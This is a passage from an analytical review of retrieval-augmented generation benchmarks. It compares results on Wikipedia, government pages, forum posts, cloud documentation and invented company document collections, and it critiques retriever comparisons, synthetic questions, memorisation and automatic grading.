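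WildGraphBench is a partial check on the GraphRAG-Bench results, because its answers come from Wikipedia's editors and not from a graph. Graph methods still had an advantage on questions that needed several sources, so the way Xiang and colleagues wrote the GraphRAG-Bench questions can't fully explain that advantage. But the method that gained most on WildGraphBench, Microsoft's global search, scored only 43.2 on reasoning about the novels in GraphRAG-Bench, about the same as plain retrieval.

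Question type also affects results on texts that aren't specialised. Han and colleagues found that, on two Wikipedia-based datasets, HippoRAG2 scored 3.0 points higher than plain retrieval on HotpotQA but 3.8 points lower on Natural Questions, whose questions usually need one passage. On MultiHop-RAG, which uses news articles, the two methods were almost equal on questions that require inferring an entity. HippoRAG2 did better on questions about time (49.9% against 30.7%) but worse at recognising questions without an answer (85.7% against 96.0%).

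In *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain on HotpotQA. With one search per question, the best graph method scored 46.7% and plain retrieval scored 19.0%. Letting the model search repeatedly raised these scores to 58.6% and 38.2%. However, the plain retriever searched all of Wikipedia, while the graph methods probably searched a smaller collection. Building a HippoRAG graph of all that text would take about 10 billion tokens at the rate Xiao and colleagues measured. On three sets of simpler questions, the average gain with one search was only half a percentage point.

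HotpotQA's mix of questions may be enough to explain the small gain that Han and colleagues found. On the novels, HippoRAG2 led plain retrieval without reranking by 1.4 points on fact questions and 12.0 on reasoning questions. If 78.2% of HotpotQA's questions are fact retrieval and we treat the rest as reasoning, the expected lead is

0.782 × 1.4 + 0.218 × 12.0 = 3.7 points.

The observed lead was 3.0. The close match may be partly due to chance, since the studies used different scores and generators, but it suggests that the supposed sparsity of Wikipedia's text explains little.

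The type of text may still matter. HippoRAG2's lead on reasoning questions was much larger for the novels, which have more links per entity, than for the medical guidelines. But comparing only two types of text cannot separate the effect of links from the effects of vocabulary, structure and what the model already knows. A better test would have people write each type of question about both Wikipedia articles and medical guidelines, without seeing a graph, and then run the same systems on both sets of questions.

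## MTRAG: Wikipedia and three other collections under one procedure

In *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues at IBM (2025) made the closest thing to a fair comparison between Wikipedia and other text. They had the same annotators use the same software to write questions about four collections, then scored the same systems on all of them. The collections are Wikipedia articles, posts from a financial advice forum, US government web pages and a cloud computing provider's technical documentation.

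MTRAG consists of 110 conversations averaging 7.7 questions each, which yield 842 tasks. In each task, a system has to answer one question, given the conversation up to that point.

### How annotators made the conversations

Annotators held conversations with a working RAG system. For each question, the system searched the collection, and the language model Mixtral 8x7B drafted an answer. The annotator then adjusted the set of passages and corrected the draft before asking the next question. The adjusted sets of passages and corrected answers became the answer key. Reviewers later rejected 16 of the 126 conversations.

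The system searched with Elser, a learned sparse retriever from Elastic. Like BM25, Elser matches words, but a neural network sets each word's weight and can add related words that the text does not contain. A search for "bad guy" can therefore find a passage that says "villain".

The procedure differed slightly among the four collections. The opening questions for Wikipedia and the forum came from existing question sets, while annotators wrote those for the other two from selected pages. The Wikipedia collection is also 2.5 to 3.7 times as large as the others, which should make it harder to search.

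### Results by collection

| Collection | Passages | Recall at 5 | Grade from language models | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 183,408 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Government pages | 49,607 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Financial forum | 61,022 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Cloud documentation | 72,442 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

The recall figures are for Elser. Before each search, a language model rewrote the question so that it made sense on its own, for example by turning "its address?" into "What is the address of Apple Inc?" The last two columns are averages for nine models given the gold passages. Four language models graded each answer against the reference answer. The overlap score combines measures of how closely an answer matches the reference answer and the passages in meaning and wording.

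The government pages were as easy to search as Wikipedia, and the models answered questions about them equally well. Recall was nine points lower on the cloud documentation, but this could be due to chance. If we treat the questions as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 19 points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the questions come from only 26 to 29 conversations per collection.

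The models had the lowest overlap scores on the forum posts, which Katsis and colleagues attribute to the posts' short, informal and often subjective style. The gap between the forum and Wikipedia is nine points on the overlap score but only three on the grades. Some of the overlap gap may reflect wording, since there are many ways to summarise an opinion. Neither measure predicts human preferences well, with rank correlations with the annotators' choices between answers of 0.24 for overlap and 0.33 for the grades.

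These results count against the view that specialised text is harder in itself. Given the right passages, the models did not do clearly worse on the cloud documentation than on Wikipedia, as they should have if technical vocabulary made passages hard to interpret. The clearest drop was on text that ordinary people wrote for one another. However, government websites and product documentation are meant for a wide audience, so the results may not apply to contracts or clinical notes.

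### First questions and later ones

A question's place in the conversation mattered much more than the collection. Elser's recall at 5 was 0.89 for opening questions and 0.47 for later ones. The 95% interval for this 42-point drop is roughly 35 to 49 points, again treating the questions as independent.

References to earlier questions seem to explain only part of why later questions were harder. Recall was only 0.48 even for later questions that made sense alone, compared with 0.42 for the rest. Annotators had instructions to vary the passages their questions needed, which may have led them to less obvious material as a conversation went on. The opening questions may also have been unusually easy, because they came from existing question sets or from pages chosen in advance.

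The drop was smaller when models received the gold passages. GPT-4o's average grade was 0.78 on opening questions and 0.76 on later ones, although its overlap score fell from 0.54 to 0.44. For this model, the difficulty with later questions was mainly in retrieval. A test of single questions about specialised documents would miss this problem in any field.

### Banking and telecoms

*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) added 666 tasks and two collections of web pages from several banks and telecoms companies to the benchmark. Elser's recall at 5 was 0.32 for banking and 0.39 for telecoms, against an average of 0.52 for the original four collections. These are the largest differences between collections in either version that involve company documents, and they show that the choice of collection can greatly affect retrieval.

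Rosenthal and colleagues give three possible reasons: the documents are longer, they contain more links, and different companies have very similar pages about products such as current accounts and credit cards. Length is unlikely to be the main reason, because the banking documents average 7.4 passages each, compared with 8.4 for the cloud documentation and 42.7 for Wikipedia. The similar pages are a better explanation, because a retriever can easily find the right kind of page from the wrong bank, just as it could find an admissions announcement for the wrong year in DomainRAG.

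If so, the difficulty comes from the collection's structure rather than its vocabulary. A set of Wikipedia articles about very similar subjects might cause the same difficulty.

MTRAG-UN also gives more evidence about questions that depend on earlier ones, which make up 46% of its retrieval questions, compared with 18% in MTRAG. After a newer language model rewrote the questions, Elser's recall was 0.52 for those that depended on earlier ones and 0.46 for those that made sense alone. A good rewriting model can evidently overcome much of the difficulty that references to earlier turns cause.

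### The SemEval-2026 competition

IBM also organised a competition at SemEval-2026, part of an annual series of language-processing contests, using new conversations about the four original collections. According to IBM's *MTRAGEval* page, teams could compete in retrieval, in generating answers from gold passages, or in the two steps together.

The organisers ranked the retrievers by nDCG@5, which is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top. A relevant passage in position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1), and the score is the sum divided by the highest sum possible. If only one passage is relevant, a system scores 1 for placing it first and 0.63 for placing it second.

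Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues (2026), in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, came second of 38 teams with a different learned sparse retriever, followed by two models that reordered its results. Caraman and Silaghi (2026), in *Caraman at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, came eighth with a mixture of BM25 and dense retrieval, also followed by reordering. Both give nDCG@5 by collection, though on different questions:

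| Collection | Lupart and colleagues, test questions | Caraman and Silaghi, development questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.645 | 0.563 |
| Government pages | 0.587 | 0.373 |
| Cloud documentation | 0.552 | 0.473 |
| Financial forum | 0.330 | 0.346 |

Wikipedia was the easiest collection for both systems, so its advantage may be larger than Elser's scores suggest. But its lead over the government pages could be due to chance in both studies, especially the second, which had only 27 Wikipedia questions. The forum's low score in Lupart and colleagues' results is much too low to be explained by sampling error. Caraman and Silaghi blame informal language, financial jargon and abbreviations such as "401k". The field's language makes search harder here, but the informality may matter as much as the financial terms.

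Lupart and colleagues found no clear drop in retrieval performance as conversations went on, but Meng and Ilvovsky (2026), who came third, report in *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* that their worst results came mostly after the fifth question. The competition had few opening questions, so neither result contradicts the large drop after the first question in MTRAG.

The results for written answers have a serious flaw. Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026) won the contest for answers from gold passages by having one model choose among the answers of seven others. In *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, they point out that all 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages. Their program replied "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing, which was right every time.

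That shortcut fails when a retriever supplies passages that look relevant. Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, scored 0.77 with gold passages and 0.54 with passages from their own retriever, which had won the retrieval contest. Their full system recognised only 22% of the unanswerable development questions. They attribute the lower score more to this failure than to poor retrieval.

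### Memory remains untested

MTRAG does not resolve the main objection to Wikipedia, that models may already remember the answers, because Katsis and colleagues did not test the models on answerable questions without documents. Similar scores on Wikipedia and government pages could mean that the models read both equally well, or that they remembered some of the Wikipedia answers and would otherwise have done worse on those passages.

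One of the published examples shows that a model's memory can affect its answers. The question is how many films the Marvel character Doctor Strange appears in, and the passages date from before the fourth Avengers film was released in 2019. GPT-4o included *Doctor Strange in the Multiverse of Madness*, which none of the passages mentions. The answer key wrongly lists *The Amazing Spider-Man* among the films, apparently because a passage mentions the character's appearances in the comic of that name.

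If models often add remembered facts about familiar subjects, their answers should be less faithful to Wikipedia passages than to passages from the other collections. The nine models' average faithfulness score was 0.68 on Wikipedia, 0.70 on the government pages and 0.71 on the cloud documentation. These differences are in the expected direction but small, and the forum posts also scored 0.68.

The 55 unanswerable questions come closest to a test without documents, since the models received no passages for them. GPT-4o declined to answer only 20% of them, and Mixtral 8x22B never declined. But the scoring gives no credit for even a true answer to these questions, so it measures how often the models attempted an answer, not how much they knew.

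Elser found only about half of the relevant passages, but GPT-4o's average grade with Elser's top five was still 0.66, compared with 0.73 with the gold passages. GPT-4o may have filled the gaps from memory, or one relevant passage may often have been enough. Running the same questions without passages would help distinguish these explanations.

### BM25 and dense retrieval

On DomainRAG's admissions pages, BM25 did much better than a dense retriever on questions about single facts. The two versions of IBM's benchmark give different results. The table shows recall at 5, first for a search with the user's latest question as written and then for a search with the rewritten question:

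| Retriever | MTRAG, as written | MTRAG, rewritten | MTRAG-UN, as written | MTRAG-UN, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| BGE-base (dense) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Granite R2 (dense) | not tested | not tested | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Elser | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

With rewritten questions, BGE-base led BM25 by 12 points on MTRAG and by two on MTRAG-UN. With the questions as written, BGE-base led by ten points on MTRAG, but BM25 led by four on MTRAG-UN. The company and product names in the banking and telecoms questions may have helped BM25, but Rosenthal and colleagues do not report BM25's scores by collection. The mix of questions also changed between the two benchmarks.

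The software can also affect scores. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) compared versions of BM25 on seven collections. A Python version scored 0.01 to 0.20 lower than the standard one, and on a collection about COVID-19 it scored 0.459 instead of 0.656. A difference that large could reverse many published comparisons.

The choice of dense retriever matters at least as much. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) reports results on 14 collections. DPR, a dense retriever from 2020, beats BM25 on only one of them, while the newer ColBERTv2 beats BM25 on 13. Five of the collections consist of Wikipedia text, including Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER, a set of claims to check. DPR leads BM25 by 16 points on Natural Questions but trails it by 10 on FEVER and 25 on HotpotQA, so the source of the text cannot explain the reversal. DPR's training on Natural Questions probably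 accounts for much of its lead there.

Dense retrieval can also have a larger advantage on specialised text than on Wikipedia. In *SQuTR* (2026), the dense retriever BGE-M3 led BM25 by 17 points on the financial forum questions and by seven on HotpotQA. One would expect the reverse if dense retrievers did well only on Wikipedia-like text.

The wording of the questions may explain more than the field does. *CoverageBench* (2026) found that a dense retriever beat BM25 on most of its collections, but not where the queries contained explicit keywords. DomainRAG's questions may also have favoured BM25, because ChatGPT wrote them from the passages. MTRAG's annotators had less opportunity to copy the passages' wording, because they typed most of their questions before the system showed them any passages for those questions.

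The disagreement therefore does not support a general rule that BM25 is better on specialised text. An organisation would have to compare current retrievers on its own documents, with questions from its own users. Combining the two methods can make the choice less important. In *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Elchafei, Emam and colleagues (2026) gave dense retrieval 50%, 70% and 90% of the weight in a combined search, and average nDCG@5 on the development questions varied by less than 0.003.

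### Bias towards Elser

Elser's lead over the other retrievers may come partly from how IBM built the benchmark. Annotators chose relevant passages largely from those Elser retrieved. If BM25 or a dense retriever finds a useful passage that Elser missed, it may not be labeled relevant and would then count as a mistake. Both IBM papers acknowledge a possible bias.

The bias could also make the collections look more alike than they are. If Elser misses many relevant passages in the cloud documentation, annotators would be less likely to mark them, so Elser's recall there would be overstated. Repeating the comparison with relevance labels based on pooled results from several retrievers would be a useful check.

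The competition results suggest that bias is not the whole explanation. Athanasiou and colleagues won the retrieval contest with Elser, which had beaten every alternative they tried by at least 8.6 points of recall at 5 on the development questions. Meng and Ilvovsky suggest that the bias may have helped the winners, but the second- and third-placed teams used other learned sparse retrievers. One of these, SPLADE-v3, also beats BM25 on 13 of the 14 collections in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, so learned sparse retrieval does well on collections that IBM's annotators did not prepare.

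### Human and synthetic conversations

Paying people to write conversations is slow and expensive, so Katsis and colleagues also had Mixtral 8x22B generate 200 conversations about the same four collections:

| | Human conversations | Synthetic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per conversation | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Different relevant passages per conversation | 16.9 | 4.6 |
| Words per question | 8.6 | 13.7 |
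| Words per answer | 97.2 | 72.4 |

The synthetic conversations repeatedly drew on the same few passages. Making the conversations longer tended to produce repetitive questions and invented answers. The questions that the model wrote to be unanswerable could often be answered at least partly from the documents.

Longer questions give BM25 more words to match, so synthetic questions might favour it. The generated questions in the Warsaw university study may have done so. Katsis and colleagues could have tested this directly, but they compared the retrievers only on the human conversations.

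All five models tested had higher faithfulness scores on the synthetic conversations. Four gained 7 to 10 points, while Mixtral 8x22B, which had written the conversations, gained 18. A model may be better at answering the kind of questions it would write. If so, a benchmark of synthetic questions could favour the model that wrote them, whatever documents the benchmark uses.

### OmniBench-RAG: nine fields with and without retrieval

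Liang, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *OmniBench-RAG*, did report the results without documents that MTRAG lacks. They tested a Qwen model on yes-or-no questions in nine fields, with these accuracy scores:

| Field | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 51.1% | 68.2% | +17.1 |
| People | 41.6% | 58.3% | +16.7 |
| Nature | 53.3% | 65.1% | +11.7 |
| Technology | 57.1% | 67.9% | +10.7 |
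| History | 42.5% | 45.1% | +2.6 |
| Society | 67.3% | 69.1% | +1.8 |
| Geography | 78.0% | 79.2% | +1.3 |
| Health | 70.0% | 51.7% | −18.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.9% | 51.3% | −25.6 |

Liang and colleagues suggest that retrieval hurt results in health and mathematics because these fields depend on rules, and splitting documents into passages breaks up the steps of an argument, but the choice of documents is a simpler explanation.

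Some of the questions came from existing sets. For the others, a program took facts from Wikipedia and applied logical rules to derive new ones, for example by reversing or negating a statement. It then used templates to turn the results into questions. In every field, the system searched for answers mostly in a few dozen research papers from the preprint server arXiv, not in Wikipedia. The example for culture is a paper about restoring damaged historical documents, which is unlikely to answer many general questions about culture.

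When the documents are unsuitable, retrieval helps little if a model can already answer correctly, and it may lead to a wrong answer. The scores roughly fit this pattern. The four fields with the highest scores without retrieval gained less than two points or lost accuracy with it, while the four largest gains were in fields where the model scored below 58% without it.

The gains are harder to explain. If "yes" and "no" are equally common answers, guessing would score 50%, yet the model scored only about 42% on people and history without retrieval. It may have favoured one answer when the other was more often correct. Adding any text to the prompt, even irrelevant text, could have changed this tendency and raised the score. Counting the "yes" answers in both conditions would show whether this happened.

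Questions based on Wikipedia are also not always easy to answer from memory. Without documents, the model did little better than guessing on culture and nature questions. It may not have known the original facts, or it may have known them and failed at the logical step. Giving it the Wikipedia passages behind each question would help to tell which, and would also show whether the losses in health and mathematics came from the fields or from the arXiv papers.

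## CorporateBench and other tests on company documents

Some recent benchmarks consist of emails, chat messages and meeting notes from fictional companies. *CorporateBench* (Hamilton, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses four invented companies because real ones "don't want to share internal communications". This reluctance is a problem for critics of Wikipedia-based evaluation, because outside researchers can't access companies' internal documents, which are among the texts that models are least likely to have been trained on.

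### Privacy against reproducibility

Outsiders can repeat a test on company documents only if the company publishes the documents and the questions. But publishing them reveals information about its business and lets AI developers collect them as training data, so later models may already know the answers.

*Benchmarking retrieval for agents on messy real-world company knowledge* (Bauer, 2026) describes 1,000 test cases that Kapa, a search software company, drew from real use of its product. A standard hybrid search scored 0.41 out of 1. A leading language model that could search only with grep, a text-matching command, scored 0.61. Kapa's default system scored the same in a fifth of the time, and its more thorough version scored 0.65. Bauer acknowledges that Kapa built all seven retrievers in the comparison. Without the underlying records, readers have to trust both the answer key and Kapa's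 versions of its rivals' methods. Turing's CompanyBench also uses a real company. It is based on a fintech firm's data warehouse, emails and customer support systems.

Other teams use documents that companies have published. *EKRAG*, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, tests retrieval on product releases, technical blogs and financial reports. Such documents contain a company's vocabulary, but models may have been trained on them.

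Inventing a company protects confidentiality, but the documents can still enter training data once they are public. RepLiQA's staged release only delayed this. A program that can generate new companies is a more lasting solution. *The Checking Problem* (2026) describes fictional financial documents that a program generates from a starting number (the seed), without a language model. The same seed always produces the same files, so an evaluator could test models with a secret seed and publish it afterwards to let others recreate the documents. This would be harder if a language model wrote the text, because its output usually varies between runs.

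### How CorporateBench keeps its documents consistent

A language model that writes thousands of company documents one at a time will probably contradict itself. Hamilton and colleagues avoid this by deciding what happened before producing any documents:

1. They define what a company can contain, such as departments, employees, projects and meetings, and how these can be related.
2. A program creates a staff hierarchy that follows these rules, then simulates 90 days of tasks, meetings and reorganisations.
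3. It stores the result as a graph of facts, including when each relationship held.
4. It generates emails, agendas, minutes and calendar entries around statements taken from the graph. The emails follow the structure of those of Enron, a collapsed energy company whose messages became public.

Suppose an employee moves from sales to marketing on day 40. An email from day 30 and meeting minutes from day 60 will list different departments, but both will be correct for their dates. The guarantee covers only the statements from the graph, so the surrounding text could still include a detail that conflicts with another document.

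The answers also come from the graph. The questions follow templates, and people checked the database queries that find the answers. One correct query can serve every question made from the same template, which makes human checking practical for 3,000 questions. But checking the queries doesn't show that the documents state each fact clearly, or that an employee would ask the question.

| Company | Industry | Employees | Documents |
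|---|---|---|---|
| Zenith | Technology | 12 | 353 |
| StreamVibe | Media | 122 | 3,925 |
| Biocure | Pharmaceuticals | 1,110 | 26,492 |
| Pound | Finance | 10,210 | 232,692 |

Each company has 250 questions about people, relationships and dates, 250 about the topics of documents, and 250 that combine the two. In two other tasks, a model must reconstruct the graph from the documents and, for the two largest companies, classify documents by topic.

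The five language models tested in *CorporateBench* did worse as the amount of material approached that of a real company. The test's limits on retrieval, ten documents and at most five tool calls per question, could cause part of the decline. Many answers are lists. If the correct list has 40 names and the retrieved documents contain ten of them, even a perfect reader has a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. In a small company the list might have only ten names, and the same reader would score 1. The companies differ in industry as well as size.

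In another condition, the models query a database of the true facts instead of searching documents. As with gold context, everything needed is available, but a model can still write a bad query. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) gives an example from company filings. Asked where most subsidiaries were incorporated, a system correctly answered Delaware but gave the number as 2,415, which was one company's count, instead of the true total of 62,504.

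Search usually gets harder as any collection grows, so worse results on larger collections do not show that company documents are harder than Wikipedia. In *OrgForge*, Flynt (2026) makes a more specific case for company documents, arguing that tests on fixed, Wikipedia-style passages miss facts that change and documents that refer to one another across different systems. Evaluators could test changing facts with dated copies of Wikipedia, but it would be harder to use Wikipedia to imitate one event that is recorded in a chat, a support ticket and a spreadsheet.

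*SynthCorp* (2026) simulates such events and uses a log of them to keep company tables and policy documents consistent. However, many of its 256 tasks are "relatively simple for frontier models", so realistic records do not guarantee a difficult test.

### EnterpriseRAG-Bench and its real comparison company

*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) contains about 500,000 documents that language models generated for a single invented technology company, Redwood Inference. More than half are Slack messages, and the rest include emails, sales records, meeting transcripts and software tickets. Most of the researchers work at Onyx, which sells search software for company documents.

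They had to prevent the model from repeating itself. When they gave it only a description of the company and asked for 100 documents, a language-model judge found that more than 40% had a very close match. They divided most of the collection into narrow topics of at most 500 documents each and showed the model the file paths of other documents on the same topic, but not their contents. They also deliberately misfiled some documents and made near-copies with altered facts. CorporateBench, by contrast, is meant to be consistent throughout, which makes its answers easier to verify but omits the contradictions that employees have to sort out.

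Sun and colleagues compared the result with some of Onyx's own records and with BrowseComp-Plus, a collection of web pages. They measured the similarity of document embeddings, where 1 is the maximum:

| Average similarity | Invented company | Onyx | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document and its ten nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Two documents in the same cluster | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
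| Two documents in different clusters | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The invented documents are as close to their neighbours as Onyx's are. This should make search harder, as similar bank pages probably did in MTRAG-UN. Sun and colleagues also expect company documents to divide into topics more clearly than web pages do, and say the figures confirm this. But the difference between the second and third rows is 0.11 for the invented company, which is much closer to the 0.09 for the web pages than to the 0.20 for Onyx.

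How similar a document is to its neighbours also depends on the size of the collection. When Sun and colleagues enlarged their test collection from 5,000 documents to the full set, neighbours became more alike and recall fell for both keyword and embedding search. The comparison in the table is therefore fair only if the collections are similar in size.

### A claim about public benchmarks

Sun and colleagues tested BM25, a search with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and an agent that explored the files with commands such as grep. GPT-5.4 wrote all the answers. These are the percentages judged correct for some of the ten question types and for the whole set:

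| Question type | Questions | BM25 | Embeddings | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 175 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 65.7 |
| Reworded to avoid shared keywords | 125 | 44.8 | 32.8 | 42.4 |
| About one project | 40 | 60.0 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Conflicting documents | 20 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Every relevant document needed | 20 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| No answer in the documents | 20 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
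| All questions | 500 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |

BM25 beat the embedding search by 17 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 23 if we treat the scores as independent. The agent scored between them, but its answers included 61% of the required facts, compared with 56% for BM25.

Sun and colleagues say the results support their premise that success on public benchmarks "does not necessarily transfer to enterprise retrieval". They suggest that embedding models were trained on too few project codenames, tickets and workplace chats. But they did not run the same systems on a public collection with questions written in the same way. Keyword search also beats some embedding models on Wikipedia, such as the older DPR on HotpotQA. Sun and colleagues' results are good evidence about which of these systems works best on Redwood Inference's files, but they do not establish the claim about transfer.

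Bauer's results are a reason for caution about real companies too. At Kapa, an agent with grep beat the standard search by 20 points, whereas here the agent lost to BM25 by eight. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the two tests used different models, search software and metrics, but neither settles which method another company should choose.

All three systems correctly handled all 20 questions that had no answer. That is much better than GPT-4.1 mini did on RepLiQA, but with so few questions the true rate could be as low as 83%. A test without documents would also be useful here, because a model might guess some answers from its general knowledge of how technology companies work, even though an invented company's facts should be unfamiliar.

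Companies already use the benchmark in advertising. Onyx calls it the first "built on company-internal data, not Wikipedia", although language models wrote the data. Onyx's own product is first on the benchmark's leaderboard. AHOY Labs (2026) announced that its system answered 79.6% of the questions correctly and returned 1.03 irrelevant documents per answer, compared with 15.7 for an unnamed competitor.

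The number of irrelevant documents depends heavily on how many documents a system returns. BM25 and the embedding search always returned ten, and most questions require only one document, so even a successful search would usually include about nine irrelevant ones. BM25 averaged 9.0 irrelevant documents and the embedding search averaged 9.3. The agent chose how many documents to return and averaged 2.0 irrelevant ones, even though its recall was lower than BM25's.

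### DoRA and the defence documents

*Domain-oriented RAG Assessment (DoRA)* (Doan, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of about 6,500 items built from defence documents, each with the passages that support its answer. The questions ask a system to find, explain, summarise, generate or provide something.

Doan and colleagues argue that public benchmarks can overestimate how well a system will work in use, because models have already read the material and do not have to show where an answer came from. Both reasons are plausible, but the main results compare models with one another on defence documents, so they cannot show how much public benchmarks overestimate performance. The models may also have read some of the defence documents, which are not necessarily secret. Only no-context accuracy would show how much of the material the models already knew.

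General-purpose models performed similarly on DoRA. The shared retriever may help to explain this. Suppose it finds the necessary passage for a share R of the questions, and a model can answer only those, at a rate g. The model's accuracy is Rg, so two models will differ by

R(g₁ − g₂).

If R is 0.5, a ten-point difference in reading shrinks to five points. Poor retrieval can therefore hide differences between language models, much as the SeedRG results suggested that familiar facts can hide differences between retrievers. Testing the models with the gold passages would show whether they read equally well.

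Training on DoRA questions made a much larger difference. It improved Llama 3.1 8B's task success by up to 26% and reduced its hallucination rate by 47%. If the same program wrote the training and test questions, the model could have learned patterns in that program's questions as well as how to use defence documents.

In a revised version of the paper, *A Benchmark Construction and Evaluation Framework for Specialist Domains*, Claude Sonnet writes the training questions and GPT-4o writes the test questions. This should reduce the benefit of learning one model's phrasing, but the two sets are still similar because they share a design, including the same five question types. Questions from people who use the documents at work would be a stronger check.

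### Questions that repeat the document's words

ChatGPT may have helped BM25 on DomainRAG by reusing the passages' wording in the questions it wrote. EnterpriseRAG-Bench gives some idea of the possible size of this effect, because its basic and reworded questions each need one document from the same collection. BM25's recall fell from 77.7% on the basic questions to 43.2% on the reworded ones, and the embedding search's recall fell from 48.6% to 24.8%.

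The sampled documents may also differ between the two types of question, so wording may not explain the whole drop. BM25 remained ahead on questions designed to favour the other method, which suggests that its lead does not depend entirely on shared keywords. But results from the basic questions alone would greatly overstate how well either method works for users who don't know the company's terms.

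*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) reverses the usual order by starting with realistic, handwritten questions and then generating the company documents needed to answer them. The question writers therefore couldn't copy a passage, but a model writing the documents could still copy words from the questions, so this method also needs a check for overlap.

Generated documents can contain other clues. Sun and colleagues found that their model favoured round timestamps and company names such as "ACME". Its chat threads also stayed on topic far more than real ones do. That removes distracting text, but it also makes more documents plausible matches for a question, so the test could become easier or harder.

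### Automatic grading and human checks

Gao and colleagues tried to make automatic grading more reliable in RAGalyst, the system they used on military, cybersecurity and bridge engineering documents. The program picks a random passage of up to 800 tokens. One language model acts as a user and asks a question about it, and another acts as an expert and writes the reference answer. Graders then discard items that fail any of three checks:

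- The passage must contain enough information to answer the question.
- The passage must support the reference answer.
- The answer must address the question.

After a RAG system has answered the remaining questions, another grader compares each response with the reference answer and scores it from 0 to 1. Gao and colleagues adjusted the instructions for this grader, and for the one that judges whether a question can be answered, so that both would match human judgements more closely. They report a strong correlation with human annotations. This is better practice than that of most studies in Brehme and colleagues' review, which used untested graders.

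A grader's scores can correlate with a person's without agreeing with them. If a grader gives every answer 0.2 more than a person would, the correlation is perfect but every score is too high. Such a grader could still rank systems correctly, but it would mislead an organisation that requires a minimum score before using a system. Agreement can also vary with the subject, since a grader that recognises a correct date may miss an error in a bridge inspection report.

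How questions are written and checked also affects what the test covers. A question about one random passage will rarely require information from several documents, and a language-model filter may remove questions that a human expert could answer but the model could not.

In EnterpriseRAG-Bench, GPT-5.4 graded its own answers. If it scored its own style too highly, it probably raised the scores of all three search methods together, which would affect their ranking less than the scores themselves. The ranking is at greater risk when the systems being compared use different models, because the grader may favour the system whose writing is most like its own.

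Sun and colleagues also used language models to correct the answer key. They pooled documents from their three search systems, the kind of check that MTRAG lacked, and had a model judge their relevance three times. They kept the original label if any of the three judgements agreed with it. This rule protects correct labels from careless changes but also keeps many wrong ones. If each judgement independently detects a wrong label 80% of the time, all three will detect it only 0.8³ = 51% of the time, whereas a simple majority would do so 90% of the time.

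Pooling can miss documents as well. Sharma (2026), in *Re:CAP*, used a model to identify topics missing from an answer and search for them. On a collection about COVID-19, this found relevant documents that keyword, embedding and combined searches had all missed, even with 500 results from each. These made up 21.2% of the relevant documents. People judged 123 of the additional documents and found that 78.9% added something new (95% interval about 72% to 86%). On live traffic, the figure was 73.9% of 180 documents.

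### Ten runs of the same questions

An agent may search differently each time it receives the same question. Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, measured this by asking a working assistant 739 questions about product documentation, ten times each. The assistant found the correct page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions, and in all ten runs for 50.9%.

About 137 questions therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Each succeeded in one to nine of the ten runs, so the average hit rate for a single run was between 52.7% and 67.6%. A developer who counted a question as a hit if any of the ten runs succeeded would report 69.4%, which is higher than a user asking once could expect.

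The assistant got the same result every time on the other 602 questions. It never found the page for 30.6% of all questions, so asking again would not have helped with most failures. If every question had had an independent 60% chance of success in each run, the assistant would have found almost every page at least once and only 0.6% of them every time.

Li traced the runs to find where they first differed. Retrieval was the largest source, at 43.9% of the divergence. In 20.1% of diverging pairs of runs, the first difference was the number of searches the agent launched at once in its first retrieval step. The answers remained close in meaning, with an average BERTScore (an embedding-based measure of similarity) of 0.90, but their wording varied much more. Answers with a high BERTScore can still differ in an important detail, such as a version number.

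An average score can be stable even when individual results are not. If each of the 137 inconsistent questions had an even and independent chance of success, the overall hit rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of

√(137 × 0.25)/739 = 0.8 percentage points.

Sharma likewise found that Re:CAP's overall recall stayed within 1% over three runs. A single run may therefore be enough to compare two systems whose scores are far apart, but it cannot show whether a user will get the same result again. The same is true of tests on Wikipedia, since the variation comes from the agent's choices.

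One solution is to report the average together with the share of questions that the system gets right on every attempt. *Beyond Similarity Search* counts a question as solved only if all three attempts pass. Such a score must be reported with the number of attempts, because a system with a 90% chance of getting a question right will pass three independent attempts 73% of the time, but ten only 35% of the time.
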